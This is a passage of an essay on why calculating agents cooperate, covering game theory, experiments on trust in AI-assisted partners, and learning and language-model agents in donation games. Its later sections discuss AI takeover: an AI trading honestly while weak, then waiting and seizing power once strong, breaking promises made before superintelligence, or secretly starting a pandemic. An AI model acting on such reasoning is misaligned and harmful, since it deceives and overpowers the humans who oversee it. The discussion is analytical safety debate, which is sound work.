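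Requiring an exact match is fragile, since two programs that behave identically may differ by a single space. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways. A result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists, even though each program's cooperation depends on the other's.

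These arrangements require each party to inspect the other's code and check that this code is what will run. Otherwise, a firm could deceive its partner by showing it one program and running another.

Cooperation in a single round can also survive imperfect reading. In *Translucent Players* (2014), a player believes that if it switched strategy, the other would detect the switch with probability α and respond. Suppose two agents in the donation game intend to help each other. If one switches to refusing, it gets b when the other fails to notice and 0 when the other notices and refuses too. Helping is at least as good when

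b − c ≥ (1 − α)b
α ≥ c/b.

This is the same threshold as for δ in a repeated game, with the chance of detection in place of the chance of another round. With b = 3 and c = 1, a one in three chance is enough. But the partner has to detect the switch before acting. If the owner changes their mind after the neighbour has finished building the first house, it is too late for the neighbour to respond, and only a disposition like Gauthier's would get the second house built.

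### Cooperating without looking

People often think less of a friend who helps only after working out how much of a sacrifice it will be. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak offered an explanation in their 2015 model, *Cooperate without looking*. In each round, before deciding whether to cooperate, an agent can check how much it would gain by betraying its partner. The partner sees whether the agent checked and can end the relationship.

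Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a round to each side and δ is 0.9, so a lasting partnership is worth 10. Betrayal would gain the agent 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 20 in the tenth. An agent that checks the gain each round will cooperate when it is 2 and betray when it is 20. If the agent doesn't check, it always cooperates, because the average gain from betrayal is 3.8, which is less than 10.

If the partner loses 15 when betrayed, it loses an average of 0.6 a round by dealing with an agent that checks (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15), so it does better to leave as soon as it sees the agent checking. The agent then gets at most one betrayal, worth 3.8 on average, instead of a partnership worth 10. A maximiser with a long enough horizon therefore has a reason not to check.

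Not looking is the agent's best choice, so this solution needs no constraint of Gauthier's kind. It works only if the partner can observe whether the agent looks, and if the agent can stay ignorant. If someone tells the agent that today's temptation is 20, it will betray its partner. An agent that estimates every payoff automatically cannot avoid looking, so great skill at calculation could be a handicap here.

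Jillian Jordan and colleagues published two experiments in 2016 on helping without weighing the cost. In one, participants could choose whether to find out the exact cost of helping before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Observers also trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy on average.

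Signals like these can be wasteful. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models people who decide whether to contribute to a joint project while others watch. Patient people are more likely both to contribute and to return trust later, so observers treat a contribution as evidence of trustworthiness. This works whatever the size of the project's benefit, so even a useless display of loyalty can signal trustworthiness, and observers may demand one even from people with a legitimate excuse.

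### When a partner may be using AI

If calculation makes people wary, they might also be wary of partners who take advice from a machine. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested this with participants recruited through the University of Bonn. In groups of four, each person received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common fund. A kept token was worth 1 to its owner, while a contributed token paid 0.4 to each of the four members. Each contributed token therefore left the contributor 0.6 worse off and gave the other three a total of 1.2.

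The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. About half knew that nobody else in their group was allowed to use it either, and they contributed an average of 9.53 tokens. The others knew that some members might be using AI, and they contributed an average of 7.39, or 22 per cent less. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). People also felt less close to members who might use AI, with an average rating of 5 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.2 in the other group.

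Other results in the study cast doubt on whether this shows that people distrust calculating partners. Participants also played a game in which everyone's return depended on the lowest effort in the group. A calculating player who expects high effort from the others should also choose high effort, so the researchers predicted that possible AI use would help. Average effort instead fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4. In the first game, people did not expect significantly lower contributions from members who might use AI, but their estimate of how much others would consider appropriate fell from 8.64 tokens to 6.61.

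AI advice is not always selfish. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models 100 times each what to contribute, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 cases and the full 20 tokens in 54. Participants may have been reacting to uncertainty, or to feeling distant from people who consult machines, rather than to calculation itself. The experiment varied only whether others might use AI, so it can't separate these explanations. It also had no repeated rounds in which people could learn how AI users behaved.

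Other experiments have given mixed results. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that trust and cooperation fell when ChatGPT took over a partner's decision. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, the drop occurred only when people knew about the AI's role, not when they were unsure whether they faced a human or an AI. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) studied groups that interacted repeatedly and found that cooperation depended on how members behaved, not on whether one was labelled an AI. Suspicion of a calculating partner may therefore matter most before people have seen how the partner behaves.

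### When the agent wants to do good

An altruistic agent can be as hard to rely on as the knave. Even though its concern for others is wide, its method is still narrow if it reconsiders every promise by asking what would do the most good. It will then let a friend down whenever a stranger needs help slightly more.

Peter Railton discussed this question in a 1984 paper, *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. Railton imagines a devoted husband, John, who says he looks after his wife because he knows her needs better than anyone and so is well placed to help. She might reasonably feel hurt to hear this. Another husband, Juan, also believes that a good life has to be justifiable by its effects on everyone, but he acts out of love for his wife and doesn't work out the effects each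 time.

Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist, a person who wants to lead the life that does the most good but doesn't assume that constant calculation is the way to do it. Juan would change his way of life if he came to believe it was unjustified. Railton accepts that Juan will sometimes do the wrong thing by consequentialist standards, for example by paying for an extra trip to see his wife when the money would do more good elsewhere. But a man who never made that mistake might be a worse husband and do less good overall. Parfit's conclusion about self-interest has the same structure, since the best disposition to have can lead to particular acts that are not best.

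The question became practical in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to improve the world. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned that maximisation is perilous because someone who maximises one thing tends to sacrifice everything else. That is dangerous unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing, and nobody knows exactly what "the most good" means. Karnofsky thought that effective altruists mostly avoided the danger, but more because of their own moderation and good judgement than because of the movement's ideas.

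Mouser (2023), in *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, criticises how effective altruists measure an individual's contribution. They often ask what difference a person's act makes, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. By this measure, a charity worker whom someone equally good could replace makes little difference, while a banker who donates half a large salary makes a lot. Mouser doesn't deny that donations can do great good, and cites an estimate of about $3,500 to save a life through vitamin A supplements. But he thinks that always pursuing the next measurable gain keeps people on a "firefighter's treadmill", rescuing one person after another without changing whatever puts them in danger. He wants effective altruists to keep giving to charity but also take part in mutual aid, in which people organise to help one another.

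Someone who calculates individually can miss the value of cooperating. Suppose ten people could complete a project that does 1,000 units of good, but only if all ten take part, and each could do 50 units of good by working alone. A person who assumes that the others won't take part sees no value in joining. But if each of the other nine is 95 per cent likely to join, there is a 63 per cent chance that all of them will, so joining has an expected value of 630 units. Joining is better than working alone as long as each of the others is more than about 72 per cent likely to join.

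All ten share the same goal here and can go on weighing every act, but they need good reason to expect the others to turn up. Past dealings or a habit of keeping promises can provide that reason. Mouser accepts that an individual calculation will often give much the same answer as a collective one if it takes other people's cooperation into account. A harder problem is that nobody can reliably estimate the value of transforming a society. Just as the hope of a job can justify any lunch, an unmeasured benefit can justify almost any project, including bad ones.

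### Choosing not to calculate

A maximiser can reply that its goal gives it reason to stop weighing every act. Suppose each promise it makes brings help worth 3 units of utility. Keeping a promise uses up 1 unit in nine cases out of ten and 11 in the tenth, an average of 2. An agent that keeps every promise therefore gains 1 unit per promise on average. One that secretly breaks the promises that would use up 11 units gains 2.1, as long as people still accept its promises. If partners sometimes detect this and refuse to deal, it gains more overall only if it gets more than 48 per cent as many deals as the reliable agent. A maximiser that expects fewer deals than that should adopt a policy of keeping its word.

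But the agent then reaches the promise it would lose 11 by keeping. Its partner has already helped, and nobody will find out what it does next. Breaking the promise now serves the agent's goal better, by the same calculation that favoured the policy. The agent will keep the promise only if something stops it from acting on the new result. A program may be unable to rewrite itself, and a person may have strong habits. A person may also have come to care about the partner, but then the payoffs have changed and the agent is no longer narrow in content.

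Railton's sophisticated consequentialist would change a way of life that turned out to be unjustified, and a friend might worry that this could happen after a promise was made but before it was kept. An agent that reviews its policy before making a promise, and not again until it has kept it, gives its partner much more security than one that can reconsider at any time.

That security has a drawback, because circumstances can change so much that keeping a promise harms everyone, including the person it was made to. People often deal with this by stating exceptions in advance, as when a builder's contract allows for floods, so the partner can decide whether the promise is still worth having. The knave's partner, by contrast, learns of the exceptions only afterwards, if at all.

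## Does a much stronger agent still gain by cooperating?

A knave who breaks a promise has to hope that his partner doesn't find out, but a much stronger agent may not care, because its partner can't do anything about it.

Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to ever resist us or make us suffer for mistreating them. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not apply. They would own things only as long as we allowed it. He wrote that society "supposes a degree of equality".

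The threshold for cooperating with a regular partner, δ ≥ c/b, supports the same conclusion. If the weaker agent's help is worth only 1.1 times what the stronger agent loses by helping, δ has to be at least 0.91. If the help is worth less than that loss, no δ is high enough.

Hume's examples were animals, the native peoples of America, and women. He wrote that Europeans' greater power tempted them to treat Native Americans like his imaginary creatures, and that the Europeans abandoned humanity as well as justice. He thought men were strong enough to deny women property as long as they stuck together, but that women could usually break up the alliance. The stronger side is often a group like this, whose members may gain by dealing with the weak separately.

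### When the balance of power is shifting

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational states from reaching one. Part of his answer is that a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise how it will behave later.

Suppose two states share an income of 1 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. If they fight, each side loses 1 and the winner takes all the income from then on. The rising state has a 0.3 chance of winning today, but a 0.8 chance from the next period on.

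If they fight today, the declining state expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and the rising state expects 2. Splitting the income 70 to 30 for ever would give them 7 and 3, which is better for both. But from the next period on, the declining state could expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from a war, so it would settle for as little as 0.1 a period, and the rising state would demand the other 0.9. Even if the rising state gave up all of the first period's income, the declining state would get only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 by keeping the peace, so it does better to attack at once and expect 6.

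Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and C the declining state's loss from fighting. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)².

In the example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01. A higher δ makes an attack more likely, because a patient state cares more about the poor terms it will have to accept later.

Neither state in this model misjudges the other or wants war for its own sake. The declining state doesn't expect the other to attack it later, since it could always give in. Fearon suggests a similar problem may have contributed to the Winter War of 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed Stalin would use the islands to press for more. A rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving away part of its new strength,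 but Finland, as the weaker side, didn't have that option.

Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism behind several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states that fear a rival will develop a decisive AI system first.

Fearon also describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. A longer future does not help, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger work only if the victim survives to retaliate.

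### What comparative advantage shows

People who can't punish a stronger agent may still be useful to it. According to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with a person and a far more efficient AI, measuring the energy each needs in joules:

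| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **AI** | 5 | 20 |

To make a video, the person has to give up one hamburger and the AI has to give up four, so both gain if the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. The person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20.

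The AI saves 10 joules by trading. But if it could take the 10,000 joules that the person was going to use, it could make 500 videos. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than not interacting, but not that it is better than seizure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He observes that Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage did not imply that Europeans would become richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. Nor did it protect horses from the glue factory once people had cars, an example that *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses at length. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work might be worth less than its feed and pasture.

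The same could happen to people. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI can replace people perfectly and needs fewer resources, human comparative advantage exists "only in theory", because AI could produce more with the resources that keep a person alive. The reply is that perfect replacement is a very big assumption, since customers may care who does the work and not just how well a narrowly defined task is done. But that reply depends on customers having something to spend, and it concerns the value of human work, not whether a stronger agent would pay for it.

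### Trade or seize?

Seizure takes effort and may fail, so even a ruthless agent has to compare it with trade. Suppose trade with a weaker agent brings a stronger one 1 per period for ever. An attempt to seize everything costs 10 once and succeeds with a probability of 0.5. If it succeeds, it brings 3 per period for ever, and if it fails, the stronger agent gets nothing more. The two choices are worth

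trade: 1 / (1 − δ)
seizure: 0.5 × 3 / (1 − δ) − 10.

| δ | Trade | Seizure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | Trade |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 | Seizure |

Seizure brings an average of 1.5 per period, 0.5 more than trade. At δ = 0.9, this extra income is worth 5, less than the cost of 10. At δ = 0.99, it is worth 50.

Patience supports cooperation only while defection brings a brief gain, as in the donation game, where an agent gains only once by refusing to help. When a much stronger agent can defect by seizure, the gain lasts, so a longer horizon makes seizure more attractive.

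The result also depends on the agent's strength. If its chance of success is below one third, seizure brings less than 1 per period on average, so no amount of patience justifies it. At a chance of 0.4, seizure is better only if δ is above 0.98. The same goal can therefore lead an agent to trade honestly while it is weak and attack once it is strong.

The stronger agent may also have reason to wait before seizing. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.99 and the agent's chance of success will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in ten periods. Seizing now is worth 140, but trading for ten periods and then seizing is worth about 245. Until then the agent behaves exactly like one that intends to trade forever, so its record gives the partner little evidence of what it will do later.

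The weaker agent can try to prevent seizure by offering the stronger one a better deal. With a 0.9 chance of success and δ at 0.99, seizure is worth 260 to the stronger agent, so the weaker one would have to offer at least 2.6 per period. That is still cooperation in the sense that both prefer it to a fight, though it looks a lot like extortion. The weaker agent is better placed if it has something the stronger one can't take by force, such as knowledge that people use well only when they are willing. If seizure would bring just 1 per period instead of 3, the stronger agent would prefer trade even if it was certain to win.

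### Has evolution favoured cooperators?

A calculation like this doesn't show how often strong agents do better by cooperating. Ivan Vendrov argued in 2022 that AI safety researchers had overestimated the advantages of planning and seeking power. He used "power-seeking" to mean trying to win conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and "cooperation" to mean looking for dealings in which both sides gain. He thought evolution had favoured the cooperators.

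Vendrov's main evidence was biomass, the total mass of each kind of organism. Bacteria, plants and fungi make up more than 99 per cent of it, and they hardly plan at all. After roughly allowing for size and speed, he singled out two groups. Humans make up about half the biomass of all large animals, and most of the rest is our livestock. Ants, termites and other insects that live in highly organised colonies make up 2 per cent of insect species but most insect biomass. Ants can't plan, but they cooperate in enormous numbers. Humans also cooperate across generations by passing on language, mathematics and scientific methods.

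The livestock in these figures weaken the argument. Cattle and chickens have enormous biomass because humans breed them, and few people would call their relationship with us a good model for the weaker side. Humans became powerful by cooperating with each other, and then used that power over other species. Soldiers in an army likewise cooperate with each other to gain power over other humans. Cooperation can therefore be a way of seeking power, whereas Vendrov treated the two as alternatives.

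Several commenters on Vendrov's essay raised related objections. One pointed out that a group can cooperate internally in order to defect against everyone outside it, as humanity does with cows and chickens. Another observed that cells, tribes and colonies all developed boundaries while competing with rivals, and that it isn't obvious how to extend their cooperation across those boundaries. The same commenter objected that even a hammer is very cooperative, since it can be used for whatever its user wants, including cracking someone's skull. Vendrov replied that symbiosis between species is common, but agreed that cooperation lasts only among entities that can punish defectors.

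Vendrov had already listed conditions that favour cooperation. There have to be other powerful agents around, and they have to meet repeatedly. It should be easy for them to hurt each other but hard to destroy each other. It also helps if they share some values, communicate well and can make binding commitments. The gunslingers don't meet these conditions because each can destroy the other, and Hume's imaginary creatures don't meet them because they can't hurt anyone. The conditions make Vendrov's argument more plausible, but limit it to agents that are not too unequal in power.

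Vendrov also pointed out that the most promising AI systems in 2022 were language models, which learn from human writing, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had become relatively less important. He allowed that this might be temporary, and the description is now dated. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* notes that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train language models.

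In a later comment, Vendrov extended the argument to empires. The Persians and Romans were often lenient towards local religions and customs, and he suggested that their empires grew by offering communities more security than those communities could expect on their own. He expected coalitions to detect and destroy power-seekers early. But he accepted that a superintelligent coalition might not respect human values any more than we respect those of ants.

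The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident that competition rewards anything good. In a 2025 talk, he imagined "locust-like" agents that want only to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants to save resources for some other purpose may fall behind them, and can't offer them a deal to slow down. He thinks some cooperation might survive because it is useful, but that competition might remove much of what people care about. One commenter objected that defenders probably have the advantage in space, in which case locusts would capture only a small part of it.

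### Would powerful AI trade with humans?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett is optimistic that AI of roughly human ability could have reason to cooperate. He imagines an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it stole or used violence, people might imprison it or switch it off, and it would make no more paperclips. If the law allowed it to own property and trade, it could buy paperclips instead. Barnett accepts that these incentives wouldn't work on an AI that valued theft for its own sake, but he thinks such goals are rare.

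A critic who debated Barnett answered that the same AI would make even more paperclips if it could trade and also get away with serious crimes. Suppose it could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its current wealth, so an AI that cared only about expected wealth would take the risk. Barnett replied that a pandemic would damage the economy the AI depended on and provoke the surviving humans to retaliate. Both replies are weaker against an AI that no longer needs human workers, as he partly acknowledged.

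They also disagreed about why people usually obey the rules. Barnett thinks social norms developed because they work, and that AI systems facing the same problems would adopt similar ones. He argues that dishonest strategies also spread when they work, as cheating with ChatGPT has in schools. The critic thinks most people care about acting in ways that those they respect would approve of, and that this is why a society can mostly trust its police, judges and soldiers. If almost everyone obeyed rules only out of self-interest, the people who enforce them would also need watching. This is the problem of Hume's knave on a much larger scale, since laws that work well when there are a few knaves may fail when almost everyone is one.

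Barnett believes that humans could remain safe even after AI became much stronger, because they would get in the way less as they lost influence. Hunter-gatherers today, for example, rarely interfere with anyone else's plans. But an agent can want something the weak have without seeing them as a threat, as European settlers wanted land. Barnett recognises this problem with wild animals, which people often kill simply by clearing forests. He expects humans to fare better than animals because humans can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities.

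Barnett cites Fearon's work to argue that rational agents with different goals have reason to bargain instead of fighting. His critic replies that the bargain would get steadily worse for humans as AI grew stronger, until it offered them nothing but a painless death. Barnett answers that AI could make the economy so much larger that humans would be better off even on poor terms. If total income rose from 3 to 300 and humans kept only 2 per cent, they would have 6. But nothing in the bargaining holds their share at 2 per cent if AI's chance of winning a fight keeps rising.

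Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* that humans could not secure their share by making a deal with AI while it was still weak. In their example, an AI that people can still shut down promises them a large share of the universe's resources if they let it become a superintelligence. Once it had become one, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect it to have no human sense of honour, which they think evolved because it was a simple way to get people to protect their reputations. Even among humans, honour has often failed when one side became much stronger, as many Native Americans found when Europeans broke their treaties.

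It wouldn't help if the young AI was sincere, either. It might be wrong about what it would want as a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare, with some caution, to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at the age of four. People also couldn't tell a sincere AI from a lying one. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. At a price of $8,000, buying makes sense if the chance that the car works is above 80 per cent. But a clever seller who can see that the buyer has no way to check will bring out a broken car, however honest most other sellers are.

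Superintelligent AI systems might trust each other by reading each other's code, as described earlier. Soares argues that such cooperation need not include humans. An agent that cooperates to get more of what it wants has no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same whatever the agent does. Suppose people guess there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI will keep a promise to share half the universe with them, and release it because an expected quarter seems a good deal. They would also have released an AI that meant to cheat them, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. Soares adds that people who understood an AI well enough to verify such a promise could probably build one that would treat them well without any deal.

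In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that an AI system that searches for whatever best achieves its goal will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. Even a rule that lying is bad may become a rule against getting caught lying. He does not think this applies to systems that mainly imitate people, since most people are not ruthless. But he expects superintelligence to require far more goal-directed search, whether it comes from language models or some other kind of AI.

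People who responded to Byrnes suggested that a system trained first on human behaviour might keep human-like goals as it became better at pursuing them. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* similarly argued that language models are not random draws from all possible minds. A planning system could also come to value keeping promises for its own sake, though it might then look for actions that only seem to satisfy that value. If such values survived, the system's utility would no longer be narrow in content, and it might keep a promise to someone who could do nothing for it.

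Much of this dispute is about different levels of capability. A paperclip maximiser might well behave as Barnett expects when it is about as capable as a human, and as Yudkowsky and Soares expect when it is far stronger. The same goal can lead to both behaviours, because the agent's strength affects whether trading or seizing serves that goal better. So evidence that AI systems trade honestly with people today is a weak guide to what a much stronger system would do, unless we know why they are honest.

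### In case someone stronger turns up

Some people argue that even a very strong agent has a reason to treat the weak well, because it may one day meet a stronger one. If strong agents generally follow a rule of sparing weaker ones, each can hope that the rule will protect it too. Barnett makes a version of this argument, comparing AI systems to people who support norms against harming the elderly because they expect to grow old. Today's most advanced AI will soon be less capable than its successors, so it might benefit from such a norm.

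Suppose sparing the weak takes 1 per cent of an agent's resources, and a stronger agent may later arrive and take everything unless the first agent has a record of sparing others. Sparing the weak is then worthwhile if the chance of such a meeting is above 1 per cent. Smaller concessions are worthwhile at much smaller chances. Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence capturing all the Sun's light would give up only about 4.5 ten-billionths of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. By the same reasoning, a chance of about one in two billion would justify that concession.

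But the agent's treatment of the weak will affect how a stronger newcomer behaves only if the newcomer knows about it, cares about it and is willing to give something up because of it. If the newcomer would take everything or be kind anyway, that treatment makes no difference. Agents may also hide their strength or lie about their past. Supporters accept that the argument depends on very good ways to investigate what agents have done.

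There is also no reason to assume that a newcomer would reward kindness to humans in particular. Soares raises this problem for a similar hope, that distant benefactors might reward a superintelligence for sparing us. They could just as well reward it for making gold obelisks, or for countless other things. Humans have rarely spared buffalo or mosquitoes out of concern that someone stronger might be watching.

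The newcomer faces the same choice. It has reason to follow the rule only if it fears an even stronger agent, and so on up to the strongest. An agent that is confident it is the strongest, and that nobody will overtake it, gains nothing from the rule.

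## Do AI agents cooperate more when the future counts for more?

Researchers can choose how patient an artificial agent is by setting its discount factor δ, which they can't do with a person. They can then give the agent a goal and count how often it cooperates. They have done this with learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error what brings the most reward, and with language models, which read a description of a game and reply with a decision.

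### How a learning algorithm values the future

In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a table with one number for each act in each situation. Each number is the agent's estimate of the total reward, discounted by δ, that it will get if it takes that act now and the acts that look best afterwards.

Suppose two Q-learners play the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and remember only the previous round. Both helped in that round, and one of them estimates that helping again is worth 10. It helps, its partner helps too, and it gets 2. It is then back in the same situation, which it still values at 10, so the value of helping based on this round is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. One round could be a fluke, so the learner moves its estimate only part of the way to 11. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way, to 10.1. If both keep helping, the estimate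 climbs towards 20, where it would stop changing because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.

The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally acts at random to find out whether another action has become better. It does not reason about its partner or plan ahead. Future rewards affect its choices only through δ, and if δ were zero it would learn only that refusing saves 1.

### Which strategies survive learning

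*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* identifies when cooperation can last among such learners. A pattern of behaviour is stable if, in every situation, each learner's action has a strictly higher long-run value than the alternative. Small errors in the estimates then correct themselves.

For pairs that remember one round, the researchers identified two stable forms of cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, grim trigger can be stable if δ is above one third, and win-stay-lose-shift if δ is above one half. A reasoning maximiser faces the same thresholds. At δ = 0.9, a learner in a win-stay-lose-shift pair values continued help at 20. If it refuses once, it gets 3, then nothing for a round, and then mutual help again, for a total value of 3 + 0.81 × 20 = 19.2.

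Grim does worse than its threshold suggests, becoming unstable when δ is high and learners rarely act at random. This is probably because a patient learner stuck in mutual refusal does better to keep offering help, in case its partner happens to try the same and cooperation restarts. A learner that does this is no longer playing grim. Win-stay-lose-shift recovers from a stray refusal by itself, and was the strategy learners reliably found in the simulations.

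Tit-for-tat is not stable at any δ. A learner whose partner plays tit-for-tat does better by always helping if δ is above c/b, and by always refusing if δ is below it, so in either case it has a reason to stop playing tit-for-tat itself. If it always helps, its partner then has a reason to start refusing.

A more forgiving version of tit-for-tat did better when agents learned which of 100 ready-made strategies to use, judging each by its long-run average payoff. The population moved from always refusing to cooperate, to tit-for-tat, and then to the forgiving version, which overlooks about a quarter of refusals. It then kept cycling between the forgiving version, always cooperating, and a strategy that does roughly the opposite of tit-for-tat, but cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent.

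Learners can also cooperate without remembering their partner, if the effects of their actions show up in their surroundings. In one version of the game, help is worth 5 while a shared resource is in good condition and 2 after it has degraded. Any refusal degrades the resource, and it recovers only when both agents help. With c = 1, helping in either condition is stable for both agents if δ is above 1/(5 − 2), or one third.

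Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups, because each member has less influence on what happens next. In a public goods game, members choose whether to pay into a common fund, which is multiplied and shared equally. The researchers used multipliers of 2.8 in good conditions and 1.2 in bad ones. By their formula, a group of four can keep contributing if δ is above 0.75, but a group of five cannot at any δ.

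For dealings with strangers, the researchers simulated image scoring with agents that were set to refuse partners with a bad reputation and had to learn only whether to help those with a good one. This avoids the main weakness of image scoring, which is that a maximiser loses by punishing cheats. But in other simulations, agents that began by refusing everyone learned the strategies of all the "leading eight" norms.

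Most of the simulations used δ = 0.999, b = 5 and c = 1. With those values of b and c, the threshold for win-stay-lose-shift is only δ = 0.25, so the simulations show that extremely patient learners can come to cooperate but give little evidence about learners near the threshold.

### How learners escape mutual refusal

Mutual refusal is also stable, and the simulated learners started there but escaped by chance. A Q-learner updates its table from a batch of recent rounds, and a small batch can differ from the long-run average. If two learners happen to try helping at the same time, helping looks better than it has been on average, and both may switch to it. If their new strategies also answer refusal with refusal, helping actually becomes the better choice.

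Larger batches make such accidents rarer, because quadrupling the batch size halves the random fluctuations. The rate of escape falls exponentially with batch size. The researchers showed this in a stag hunt, a game in which both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria even in a single round. Two cooperators got 4 each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player cooperated, it got nothing and the defector got 2. With these payoffs, it takes a much smaller accident to start cooperation than to end it. The exponent in the formula for leaving cooperation is 64 times the one for leaving defection, so learners spend most of their time cooperating.

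Learners can cooperate even when it is not in their individual interest. Suppose two learners play repeated donation games with no memory of earlier rounds, so neither can reward or punish the other. If both start with optimistic estimates and rarely experiment, they can still help almost all the time. When refusing begins to look better, both refuse and soon learn how little mutual refusal brings. They rarely try helping in the meantime, so their estimate of its value stays high and they return to it. With b = 2, c = 1 and 1 per cent of acts chosen at random, helping is the favoured act about 99 per cent of the time. This cooperation vanishes if they choose more than about 29 per cent of their acts at random. Cooperation alone therefore does not show that learners have learned the value of the future.

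### Patience, learning speed and reputation

In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied δ and the learning rate together. They placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each learner had a reputation between 0 and 1, which rose when it cooperated and fell when it defected. Cooperation emerged only when δ was high and the learning rate was low. Fast learners replace what they learned over many rounds with the latest result, and defecting brings an immediate gain.

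However, these learners were not purely selfish. The better their neighbours' reputations, the more their reward depended on the neighbours' average payoff instead of their own. This changed what the Q-learners were maximising, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a change in how agents use social information that leaves the payoffs alone. In the tests of δ, cooperating lowered a learner's own average payoff by 0.42 and raised its neighbours' average by about 0.36. Once the neighbours' average reputation passed roughly 0.54, cooperating increased the learner's immediate reward, whatever δ was. Patience may have helped the population reach that point, but the study does not show that patience alone is enough to make selfish learners cooperate.

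### Language models among strangers

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested whether eight language models would help strangers in the donation game, where the helper gives up c = 1 and the recipient gains b = 5. Nine copies of the same model took turns as helper and recipient, and no pair met twice. The prompt described the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and told it to maximise its own total payoff, discounted by a stated factor δ. In some games, the recipient then posted a public message about what the helper had done, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

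The researchers told some agents that the game would last exactly 36 rounds and others that it would continue indefinitely, though they stopped every game after 36. They ran each condition five times, which makes 180 decisions. The table shows how often agents helped.

| Model | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
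| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| **Chat models** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% |
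| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% |

A maximiser has no reason to help if there is no gossip or if the last round is known in advance. With gossip and no known last round, helping can be an equilibrium if δ, the weight on future payoffs, is at least 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini come close to this prediction in every condition. GPT-4o Mini's rate of helping hardly changes with δ and is almost as high when the last round is known.

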